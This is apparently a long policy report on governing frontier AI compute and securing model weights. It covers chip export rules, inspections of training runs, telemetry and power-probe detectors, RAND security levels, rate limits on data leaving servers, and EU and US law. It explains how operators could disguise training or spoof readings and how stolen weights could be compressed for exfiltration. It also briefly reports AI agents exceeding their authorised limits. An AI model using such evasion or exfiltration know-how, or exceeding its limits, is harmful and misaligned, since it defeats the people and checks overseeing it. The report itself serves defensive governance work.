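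The rule selects customers by the country of their headquarters or parent company. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Belarus, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and North Korea among the countries covered. Selecting by country makes sense if the main danger is a hostile government or a company that works for one, but it is a poor way to find terrorists, criminals or cults. Aum Shinrikyo, which killed people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, was based in Japan, which the rule does not cover.

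American data centres are another gap. National Law Review explains that chips installed in the United States have not been exported, so the rule's text does not restrict access to them, even for a Chinese customer. The 2024 proposal would have covered part of this gap because it applied to foreign customers of American cloud companies:

| Customer and provider | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
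|---|---|---|
| Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s from an American cloud company in Virginia | Identity check, and a report if it trains a large model of concern | Not covered |
| Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s from a Malaysian company in Malaysia | Not covered, unless the provider resells an American service | Licence needed |
| French company renting 1,000 H100s from an American cloud company in Virginia | Identity check, and a report if it trains a large model of concern | Not covered |
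| American company renting 1,000 H100s in Virginia | Not covered | Not covered |
| French group renting eight H100s in Malaysia | Not covered, unless the provider resells an American service | Not covered |

Egan and Heim's scheme would do better in one respect, because its compute threshold can apply to customers of every nationality. But most groups planning an attack would not need to rent enough hardware to cross it. The operators of the espionage campaign that Anthropic found in 2025 used Claude through ordinary access to a hosted model, so a check on people who rent chips would not have applied to that use.

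Even an accurate identity check only establishes who someone is. It can stop a customer who is already on a watchlist and help police trace a user after an attack, but it can't distinguish a biologist with harmful intentions from a well-meaning colleague who rents the same number of chips.

### Checking a training run after the fact

The November rule also distinguishes between uses. It exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for users of online shops and social media. A company relying on the exemption must report the arrangement to BIS. But chips that can run a recommender system can also train a language model, and a customer's identity documents will not show which the customer is doing.

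Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check claims about training in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model from DeepMind. His aim was to let governments enforce rules on large training runs, including under a treaty, without taking copies of developers' models. The scheme works in four steps:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory and records a fingerprint of it, known as a hash. Any change to the weights changes the fingerprint, but no one can reconstruct the weights from it.
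2. The developer keeps the snapshots and a record of how it trained the model, including the code, the data and a series of saved versions.
3. An inspector reads the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer must match each one to a declared training run.
4. The inspector re-runs randomly chosen segments of the training, starting from one saved version and checking that the result matches the next.

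Random sampling keeps the third step manageable. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 5% of them for an undeclared run. A random sample of 90 chips has a 99% chance of including at least one chip from that run (1 − 0.95⁹⁰). Detecting the run this way assumes that every chip in it recorded at least one fingerprint and that the inspector can read the fingerprints reliably.

The cost of the fourth step depends on how much of the record is false. If a developer divides its record into 1,000 equal segments and forges 10% of them, an inspector who re-runs 30 has a 96% chance of choosing at least one forged segment. For the $125 million run in the earlier example, re-running 30 segments would cost about $3.75 million. If only 1% are forged, the inspector would have to re-run 258 segments for a 95% chance, at a cost of about $32 million. The method is therefore much better suited to catching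 a largely invented record than a small false detail.

A re-run also rarely reproduces the original exactly. Chips round off numbers, and when thousands of them work in parallel, the order of the additions can vary, so repeating the same training run gives slightly different weights. The inspector has to accept small differences, and a dishonest developer can try to hide a false record within that margin. Researchers have already forged early versions of such proofs. Besides helping to enforce limits on the size of training runs, a secure version could support a developer's claims about its training data.

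Shavit's scheme also needs a reliable chip registry, because an inspector can't sample a developer's chips if the government doesn't know about them. Shavit therefore proposed monitoring the chip supply chain as well as the chips themselves.

### Signed records of use

In a simpler check, each chip would keep a running total of its work and sign it with a secret key, as in the attestation described earlier. An inspector would compare the totals with the jobs the owner had declared. This would not require seeing any weights or training data, but the records would have to be nearly complete.

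For example, 100,000 H100s provide 36.5 million chip-days in a year. The earlier run of 10²⁶ FLOP took about 2.9 million chip-days, or 8% of the total. An owner who could leave 8% of the year's chip-days unexplained could carry out an undeclared run above the main US threshold.

Current AI chips already measure their power use, temperature, clock speed and data traffic. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, explain that an inspector can't simply rely on these readings because software under the operator's control collects them. A dishonest operator could report invented values or replay old ones. They recommend research on tamper-resistant ways of reading the data and on attestation. If the chip signed each reading together with a new random number from the inspector, the inspector could detect a replayed reading.

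A signed total would still show only how much work the chip had done. Training a model and answering users' questions could take the same number of operations, so an inspector would need to know something about the pattern of the work to tell them apart.

### Can an inspector recognise training?

Two studies from 2026 tested whether such patterns reveal training. Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting hidden ML training with zero-overhead telemetry* used the chips' own readings, taken about once a second. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current flowing into a chip with a probe clamped around its power cable. In principle, an inspector could own such a probe and read it without the operator's help.

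Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings on a single Nvidia H200. The recordings covered 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, both in use and during three kinds of training, and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A classifier then labelled each recording as training, inference (the use of a finished model) or non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not been trained on. Its average F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 0.955 out of 1 across the three categories.

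The classifier works because training has stages that inference lacks. After processing a batch of data, the chip calculates how to adjust the weights and then updates them. The update mostly involves moving data in and out of memory, so the chip's power use drops in a recognisable way.

Both studies also tested operators who try to disguise training as inference. For the harder test, the researchers trained the classifier on all but one type of disguise and then tried it on the type they had left out:

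| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The chip's own readings | Current in the power cable |
| Readings per second | About 1 | 10 million |
| Length of each observation | 15 to 60 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Types of disguise | 20 | 4 |
| Result on an unfamiliar disguise | 98.2% accuracy on average | At least 99% of training detected for three types |
| Result on the hardest type | 42.6% | 48% to 88%, depending on the model |
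| Who controls the measurement | The operator | The inspector |

The figure for the hardest type of disguise matters more than the average, because a determined operator would not choose a disguise at random. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their worst result to at least 98% by adding a rule that detects the drop in power during a weight update. But they designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so the result does not show how well the rule would work against a new one. Preparing for disguises also made a large difference elsewhere, as a classifier trained only on undisguised work caught the hardest type between 30% and 74% of the time.

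In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69%, so the same work would take roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. If the same slowdown applied to the $125 million example, which goes well beyond anything they tested, the run would cost about $174 million to $407 million. The operator would also need more chips or more time, which would give a registry or an inspector more opportunities to detect the run.

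The test conditions favoured the detector in several ways. Each workload ran continuously in a loop, whereas a commercial service has quiet and busy periods. Every training recording contained at least one complete weight update, but updates in a very large run can be further apart, so an inspector might need to observe for longer. Frontier training also involves thousands of linked chips that wait for one another, and results from a single H200 cannot establish what that looks like from outside.

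False alarms could be a bigger problem than missed runs. Gargiulo and Kulp set their additional rule so that it mislabelled none of the ordinary recordings they used to calibrate it, but a commercial data centre runs a far wider range of work. If a detector wrongly reported training in 1% of ordinary observations, checking 10,000 chips once would produce about 100 false alarms. Repeated checks would remove many of these, because a real training run continues for weeks, but repetition would not help if some kind of legitimate work always resembled training.

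These studies support using the detectors to choose which chips to inspect more closely, rather than to prove a violation. Ansari's 2026 reviews of hardware and run-time mechanisms similarly found that accuracy falls when a job runs across several providers, and that controls on models in use are inadequate against a state that runs the model itself.

Recognising training would also do little to identify catastrophic misuse. A person who asks a downloaded model for help with a pathogen is running inference, like any other user. Work on a small biological model would register as training, but so would legitimate work in a university laboratory. The detectors are much more useful for checking a rule such as "no undeclared training above 10²⁶ FLOP" than for detecting whether someone is using a model to plan an attack.

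### Privacy, secrets and cost

Identity checks spread commercial information as well as personal data. Under the November rule, a data centre may have to tell its chip supplier who owns its customers, and the supplier must be able to pass this on to BIS. A cloud company's customer list is valuable to competitors, and some customers will not want a chipmaker to know which projects they are paying for. A certified third party could hold the details and tell the supplier only whether a customer passes, though BIS would have to accept that as enough.

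Close physical monitoring could also expose the models themselves and users' data. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which outsiders used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of models. Other researchers reconstructed users' text from information about which parts of a mixture-of-experts model were active. An inspector's probe could therefore be used to steal the weights that governments want companies to protect.

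Their classifier did almost as well on recordings reduced 256-fold, to about 39,000 readings a second. As a partial solution, inspectors could therefore use sensors that physically cannot record faster than that, and analyse the signal on the device so that only the label leaves the building. A slower sensor would probably reveal less about the model, but the study did not measure how much.

Shavit's scheme protects secrets differently, by having chips record fingerprints of the weights instead of publishing the weights themselves. The re-runs still require someone to handle the real weights and data, and would have to take place on computers that both the developer and the inspector trust. That is difficult to arrange within one country and harder between rival countries.

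Telemetry is the cheapest way to monitor workloads because the chips already produce the data and collecting it does not slow them down. Outside probes require access to the hardware, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect them to require continuous on-site monitoring too. Few agencies could afford to put a probe on every chip in a cluster of 29,000, so inspectors would have to probe a sample of chips and move the probes without warning. Identity checks need no equipment, but every supplier and data centre has to keep paying for them, including the many with no suspicious customers.

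### Chips already sold

Millions of AI chips are already in use, and some of these methods can cover them better than others. Identity checks can start at once because they depend on contracts and company records rather than chip design. The two studies showed that telemetry and outside probes also work with existing hardware. Shavit's snapshots would need new built-in software, which an owner could refuse to install or try to remove. Trustworthy signed records may require new circuits, so a law requiring such records would mainly affect future chips.

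This disadvantage shrinks with time. If the compute in the largest training runs keeps growing about fourfold a year, frontier developers will soon need many more chips, most of which could include the new features. But older chips would remain useful for running open-weight models and training small specialised ones, the activities a terrorist group could most easily afford.

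## What does it take to keep model weights from being stolen?

A thief could run a stolen frontier model on very little hardware. The model in the earlier example has one trillion parameters and cost about $125 million to train. At one byte per parameter, its weights fill one terabyte (TB). An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model would fit on 16 chips, or two ordinary servers, which would cost about $29 an hour at the rental price used earlier. A chip registry would probably miss so few chips, so the best chance to stop a thief is before the weights leave the company.

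### One file, many copies

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses on the weights rather than a developer's other secrets because they contain the combined result of the computation, the data and the researchers' improvements to the training method. A thief who has the weights needs only some chips and the architecture (the network's design) to run the model, and the weights may reveal the architecture.

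Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. An engineer can remember an architecture but not a terabyte of numbers, and copying that much data takes time. Most employees who work with a model need only its outputs, not read access to its weights.

Selling access to the model makes the weights harder to protect, because the company has to keep them constantly loaded on machines that answer requests from the internet. If it served customers on 29,000 H100s, it could be running roughly 2,000 copies of the example model at once. The company also has to protect the weights during training, research and internal use, and sometimes at the site of another organisation that runs its own copy of the model.

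A company can't recall model weights once they are stolen. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites reports on the LLaMA leak described earlier and on the leak of a model from the French company Mistral, which Mistral's chief executive confirmed in January 2024.

There seems to be no public record of an outside intruder stealing the weights of a closed frontier model. This is only weak reassurance, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state operations they knew of had never become public. Intruders have also breached Google and Microsoft, which both invest heavily in security.

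### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at frontier AI companies. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and abilities, then defined a security level (SL) to match each class.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access records, regular software updates |
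| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or look for easy targets | Weights only on servers, encrypted transfers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted interfaces, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can mount more than 100 a year | Encryption during use, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
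| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

SL5, the highest level, is defined more cautiously than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacks in its class, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a theft. If a company stopped 95% of attacks, 20 independent attempts would still have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰).

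For catastrophic misuse, the step from SL2 to SL3 is especially important because RAND puts well-resourced terrorist groups in the third class of attackers. A company at SL3 could probably keep its weights from terrorists and criminals acting without a state's help. SL4 and SL5 are mainly meant to defend against states, which might use a stolen model themselves, share it with an ally or lose control of it.

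RAND offers the levels as a guide, not a certification scheme. A thief needs only one way in, so a company can't average its scores or make up for an unguarded server room with excellent software security. The experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed sharply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

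### The main defences

A company first has to know where every copy of the weights is. RAND recommends keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems, because most other protections depend on this. Guards and alarms around the main copy do little good if someone has left another copy on a poorly protected test machine.

When fewer people have access to the weights, a thief has fewer employees to bribe, threaten or impersonate. Some of RAND's experts said weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others considered such a large cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

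Restricted interfaces make the disagreement less important. A researcher can submit an experiment and receive the result without being able to copy the weights. The interface should be simple and contain little outside code, since every extra feature could contain a flaw. For the most sensitive actions, the company can require a second person's approval, so that one dishonest employee or one stolen account is not enough to carry them out.

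Companies routinely encrypt stored files and data in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware. Before receiving the key, the hardware can prove that it is running approved software, a process called attestation. This keeps someone who controls the rest of the machine from reading the weights.

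RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next big improvement, but it was not ready for production in mid-2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) still found gaps in the technology. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, and chipmakers' security claims do not cover physical attacks.

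An insider-risk programme combines background checks, training, monitoring and a way for staff to report concerns. It also helps against outsiders who have taken over an employee's account, because their behaviour may look unusual. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a major source of risk, yet the SL2 benchmark is not designed to stop them. Incidents in 2026 in which AI agents exceeded their authorised limits suggest that the model itself could become an insider threat.

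Supply-chain checks guard against products being compromised before they arrive. The company keeps an inventory of its software and suppliers, chooses its hardware sources carefully, and inspects important components before and after installation. At SL5, RAND would allow only software and hardware that the company made itself or bought from an extremely reliable source.

Independent testing shows whether these protections work. At SL3, RAND calls for testing by an elite, well-funded outside team that has access to the system's design and code and also tests what an insider could do. At SL4, testers repeatedly try to extract the weights. An auditor who only checks a list of controls can confirm that the company has them, but not that they would stop a capable thief.

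### How long would it take to copy the weights?

Weights are far larger than the text a model normally sends out, so a company can limit the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold them. The minimum time for a theft over the network is then:

t = S ÷ r

Here S is the size of the file and r is the maximum rate. For a 1 TB file and a limit of 1 megabyte (MB) per second:

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

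During that time, the company could notice the traffic, close the connection and change the credentials the thief was using. Compressing the file or having a faster permitted channel would reduce the time:

| Amount of data to move | Limit | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 1 MB per second | 11.6 days |
| 0.5 TB (compressed to half) | 1 MB per second | 5.8 days |
| 0.25 TB (compressed to a quarter) | 1 MB per second | 2.9 days |
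| 1 TB | 10 MB per second | 28 hours |
| 0.25 TB (compressed to a quarter) | 10 MB per second | 7 hours |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole channel, which would leave customers with no service and be noticed quickly. A thief who used a tenth of it would need ten times as long. The limit also has to cover the combined traffic from all of a company's sites. If ten sites each hold a copy and can each send 1 MB per second, the total is 10 MB per second.

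*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) treats compression as a reason to limit uploads to the minimum that legitimate work requires. That minimum depends on the service. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so a limit of 1 MB per second allows around 250,000 tokens per second. If each active customer receives 50 tokens per second, that is enough to serve 5,000 people at once, far too few for a popular chatbot. Images and speech need much more data than text, so the paper suggests generating them on separate machines. The machines with the language model's weights would then only have to send out text.

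This explains why RAND found "heated debate" about output limits. Some experts considered them extremely useful and saw little burden on legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt the service.

Compression can also help the defender. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that text generally compresses much better than weights, so a company that compresses its model's answers can cap outgoing data at a lower rate. If the answers shrank tenfold, the same 5,000 customers would need only 0.1 MB per second, and moving 1 TB at that rate would take 116 days. The paper also describes a service in which the most capable model sends only very short answers to a weaker one, which writes the full text for the customer.

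Another safeguard is to let a message leave the server only if it matches an incoming request. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends this rule, along with traffic monitoring and identity checks on users, because it would force a thief to send requests from outside, which could leave a trail.

Extra time helps only if someone notices the theft. According to RAND, most of the intruders known as advanced persistent threats go undetected for years. Thiergart and colleagues therefore propose that hardware enforce a limit low enough to prevent theft even if nobody detects the intruder. To make the 1 TB transfer last a year, the limit would have to be about 32 kilobytes per second. This would carry 8,000 tokens a second, enough for 160 people at the same speed, which could suit a small research team but not a public service. The method also fails if the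 model's legitimate output is nearly as large as its weights.

### What companies claim

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger security because it could not rule out that its latest Claude model might help someone develop biological weapons. It reported more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, a list of programs allowed to run on employees' computers, and preliminary limits on outgoing data. Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers and acknowledged that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

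In 2026 Anthropic began publishing safety goals and risk reports. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* prioritizes preventing the theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models. Anthropic calls the goals in its roadmaps public targets it will grade itself against, not hard commitments.

Outsiders may get a larger role in checking security. Since April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews of the risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. The first report under the new system has a section on Anthropic's notable security controls, so a review could cover them. But reading a company's description of its defences is a much weaker check than trying to break through them.

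Google also strengthened its security in 2025, after finding that a version of its Gemini model was approaching the point where it could help users carry out damaging cyberattacks. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) describe the case in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND study. They found notable differences between leading developers' security frameworks, including which capabilities call for more protection and which controls each company intends to use.

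Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, thinks the companies have promised too little. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he notes that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 isn't meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. He also says OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These criticisms concern the companies' policies as of 2025, and either may have promised more since.

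In a talk called *Security*, the head of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies on security, roughly estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. The speaker thought a few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, but noted that companies do not disclose their security levels publicly. If the estimate is right, many of these developers could not yet rely on keeping out the terrorist groups and criminal syndicates in RAND's third class.

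All these accounts come from the companies or from experts who judged them without a published test. An outside team could test a company's defences and publish the security level they reached without revealing any weaknesses.

### A draft standard for SL5

The Task Force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its draft standard assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 people working for several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of public knowledge.

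Under the draft, a company develops, trains and internally uses its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Only tested and cryptographically signed code can run in an enclave, and hardware limits how much data can leave. Other experiments run in separate, confined environments without direct access to the weights.

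The draft bases its building requirements on the rules US intelligence agencies use for rooms where people handle secret material. Shielding blocks radio signals, staff may not bring in wireless devices, and at least two people with the company's highest clearance must be present at all times.

This design is mainly for a company whose best models do much of its AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect that such a company would get more value from using its models internally than from serving customers, so it would lose less by isolating them. A public chatbot can't be cut off from the internet in the same way. RAND's SL5 benchmark makes an exception for weights in production use. RAND concluded in 2024 that ordinary commercial products and practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. For now, a company that wanted SL5 protection for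 a model would probably have to keep it from the public.

The six-month activation period creates another gap. If tests on a finished model showed that it needed SL5, its weights could remain under weaker protection for half a year. To avoid this, the company would have to activate SL5 before training, when it would know least about what the model could do.

Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private background checks can be good enough, or whether anyone can reliably detect data planted to corrupt a model. They are also unsure whether encryption can protect long-distance links against the most capable states. If it can't, large data transfers between enclaves would have to use encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across distant sites.

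The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists the group's planned results, which include both working prototypes and proposals for research partnerships with government agencies. US government guidance for AI systems starts from a much lower level of security. A January draft from NIST (2026), the federal standards institute, covers the use and fine-tuning of predictive AI and assumes an organisation already has NIST's standard controls for "moderate"-impact systems.

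### The cost of high security

Nevo estimates that building full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Even $10 billion would pay for 80 training runs like the $125 million example. But his figure covers whole facilities, and companies already spend heavily on ordinary data centres, so the extra cost of security could be much smaller. He suggests starting with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them from scratch.

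The lower levels are far cheaper because they consist largely of good practices that many companies already follow. According to RAND, costs and effort then rise significantly with each level, and SL4 requires sacrificing much more productivity and convenience than the levels below it.

The draft standard would slow research. Programmers often write a few lines of code, run them and immediately adjust them, but the standard bans such interactive work inside a weight enclave. All code must first be tested and signed. Visitors need an escort, and staff can't make video calls from the secure area. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures like these, over both their cost and their benefit.

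Some measures also take years to prepare. An AI company has to ask chipmakers for new security features while a chip is still being designed, and secure buildings and vetting programmes take time to set up. So Nevo and the Task Force both recommend building the capacity early and deciding later whether to use it. This would avoid most of the immediate slowdown in research, but someone would have to pay for facilities that might never operate at SL5.

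Competition gives each company a reason to delay improving security. Nevo points out that a company bears only part of the harm if someone steals its model, while its rivals gain if it alone slows down to protect it. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge the opposing argument that developers already have strong commercial reasons to protect their intellectual property, and the money and skills to do so. This argument is fairly persuasive for theft by a competitor but less so for theft by a terrorist group, which could do great harm to others even if it took no customers from the company.

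Even perfect security for the weights would not protect all of a company's valuable knowledge. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied the methods that make AI training more efficient. People remember these insights and discuss them in messages, documents and conversations, so a company can't secure them all in one place. Protecting them at the two highest security levels might mean restricting researchers' travel and communication.

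A state with enough chips could use stolen methods to train its own model more cheaply. A terrorist group would usually still lack the hardware and staff for frontier training, so even if some methods leak, securing the weights remains more useful against terrorists than against states.

### Can companies reach SL5 without government help?

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would likely require help from the national security community. Nevo says that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states. He thinks a suitable data centre is unlikely without US government support. Under his plan, the government would own the full-scale facilities and run them with companies, like the Energy Department's national laboratories.

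Governments have some resources that companies can't easily replace. A company can interview job applicants and check their references, but the draft standard's vetting scheme only approximates a government security clearance. Some of the strongest network encryption devices are available only to the US government and its contractors. Intelligence agencies may also know which groups are trying to steal a model and how those groups operate.

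Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, and looked at seven existing US security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical facilities and health data. They identified four kinds of voluntary help: developing standards, sharing intelligence, testing companies' defences, and giving developers access to government vetting programmes. Nevo proposes more demanding tests, in which US agencies would use the methods of a highly capable state against strategically important AI systems every quarter.

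CSET notes that agencies can't share some intelligence without exposing their sources, but they could teach companies what they have learned from running secure facilities. It also warns that even developing the option to protect weights from states could take years, because it is hard to secure a model while many untrusted people are using it.

Mitch and colleagues expect voluntary help to improve security only in some areas and at the companies that choose to take part. They compared it with three stricter approaches:

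| Approach | Level of security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | High | High | High |
| Security conditions for selling to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | Low |

The researchers based these ratings on judgement rather than measurement. They also warn that strict rules could favour large companies that can afford to comply, and could slow American developers while foreign competitors face no similar limits.

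Government help also depends on whether a company can trust its own government. In most of its analysis, RAND assumes that the thief is a foreign state working in secret, but it expects companies to have a significantly harder time protecting their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against targets at home.

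## What do governments require of model-weight security?

Governments have tried four kinds of legal duty to get developers to protect model weights. From weakest to strongest, a developer may have to describe its security, follow a security plan that it has published, reach a level of protection set by law, or obtain a licence before the weights, or access to the model, cross a border. The difference matters most for a company whose protection is poor:

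| Duty | What a poorly protected company must do | Main examples | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe security | Describe it truthfully | Biden's 2023 order and the rule proposed under it | Order revoked, rule never took effect |
| Follow a published plan | Keep its own promises, however modest | California and New York laws | California's in force, New York's from 1 January 2027 |
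| Reach a stated level | Improve until its protection is adequate | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force |
| Obtain a licence | Wait for officials to agree | AI Diffusion Rule, June 2026 directive | Rule rescinded, directive lifted |

### Descriptions and published plans

A duty to describe security can show officials which developer is most exposed, but it can't make that developer improve.

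California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan that covers how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws, and New York's also requires a published plan. The federal FRONTIER Act, still a bill, would make large developers submit audit results and report stolen weights.

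The state can enforce a published plan, but the company chooses what to promise, and a precise promise is easier to break. A company that promises two-person approval for every access to its weights violates the plan the first time an employee accesses them alone, while it is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise of "appropriate access controls". A law of this kind can therefore encourage vague plans unless customers, investors or officials press for detail.

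### The European Union's required level

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Convergence Analysis (2024), an AI policy research group, found that the Act gave little or no guidance on how to protect a model or how strong the protection should be. The group also found that China's rules protected personal and training data but contained no specific requirement to secure weights.

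The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Signing is voluntary. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that declines to sign, as Meta did, has to show compliance another way.

A signatory first sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its protections are meant to stop. The goal must include outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company should expect given what its models can do now and are likely to do later. The company then has to put protections in place that meet the goal. An appendix lists measures such as:

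- a register of every device and location that holds the weights
- encryption of the weights in storage and in transit
- restricted interfaces for staff and software that use the weights
- background checks on people with access
- independent security reviews

A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

The Code lets a company write its own security goal, but the goal must cover criminals, terrorists and insiders, so the Code goes further than a duty to follow a published plan. These attackers roughly match the third of RAND's five classes. The goal must cover foreign states only if the company should expect them to attack. A developer of a highly capable model would struggle to argue that no state wants it, but the Code leaves room for disagreement about how strong a defence against states has to be.

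The commitment lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already available for download. If open-weight models trail closed ones in other fields by about as much as AISI found in cyber ability, a frontier model could lose this protection about half a year after its release. The exemption is reasonable if a thief could download a better model, but "less capable" is hard to judge when one model is better at programming and another at biology.

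The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that Articles 91 and 92 let the Commission demand information and documents, evaluate models, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it issued binding information requests that month. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

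An information request from the Commission resembles the questions BIS planned to send American companies in 2024, but the Commission can penalise a company if it decides that the security described is inadequate. The Commission may still depend heavily on documents, because evaluating a model doesn't test whether someone could break into its developer's network.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States went further on paper in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, when BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required a licence to send the weights of certain advanced models to any other country. Global Relay's *New US framework for AI diffusion* reports that the government wanted to keep such models from people who might use them for chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, mass surveillance or human rights abuses.

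The rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless their weights were published. It also exempted any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. If matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ needed no licence. The threshold would rise as published models improved. The exemption would have been awkward to apply, because a developer would have had to estimate how many operations it takes to match someone else's model, and better training methods keep lowering that number. A company could ask BIS to confirm that its model was exempt.

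BIS would normally have refused a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside a list of 19 places that included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Recipients based in the listed places could have received weights without an individual licence, including at sites in most other countries, if they stored the weights in a facility that met the rule's security conditions.

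Those conditions set a much more specific level of protection than the European Code does:

- The data centre had to meet the controls behind FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for cloud services that hold unclassified federal data.
- It had to treat weights as information whose loss would cause the most serious category of damage.
- An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance every year.
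- The rooms that held the servers could have no windows.
- The site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

One of the additional controls called for testers to try to get past the building's physical barriers, so the assessment involved more than reviewing paperwork.

The rule also applied US law to the weights of models above the threshold that were trained abroad on chips under US export controls, including fine-tuned or compressed versions. A cloud company that helped a customer from an unlisted country train such a model was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export it.

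Approved data-centre companies could not train a covered model in an unlisted country without permission, but they could fine-tune one there using up to 25% of its original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that allowed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, two and a half times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The companies could also let customers anywhere use a hosted model over a network. BIS said it would prohibit this only if it put equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States.

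A licence requirement does little against theft because it governs deliberate transfers, such as a developer sending its model to a foreign data centre. The rule's storage conditions did address theft, but mainly of copies held abroad. The rule would not have required an American developer to improve the protection of weights it kept in the United States, unless the developer sought approved status. Those weights could therefore have been less secure than copies abroad.

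No one had to meet these conditions. According to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until 15 January 2026 to comply with certain provisions, including the main security conditions. On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* says that the head of BIS told enforcement officials not to enforce it.

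The text nonetheless stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which the law firm Pillsbury says left companies to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. The rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026 rescinded most of the text. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the new rule described it as never having been enforced. Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule kept some of the chip provisions but removed the export classification for model weights, so BIS no longer has a licence requirement written specifically for weights.

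### The June 2026 controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

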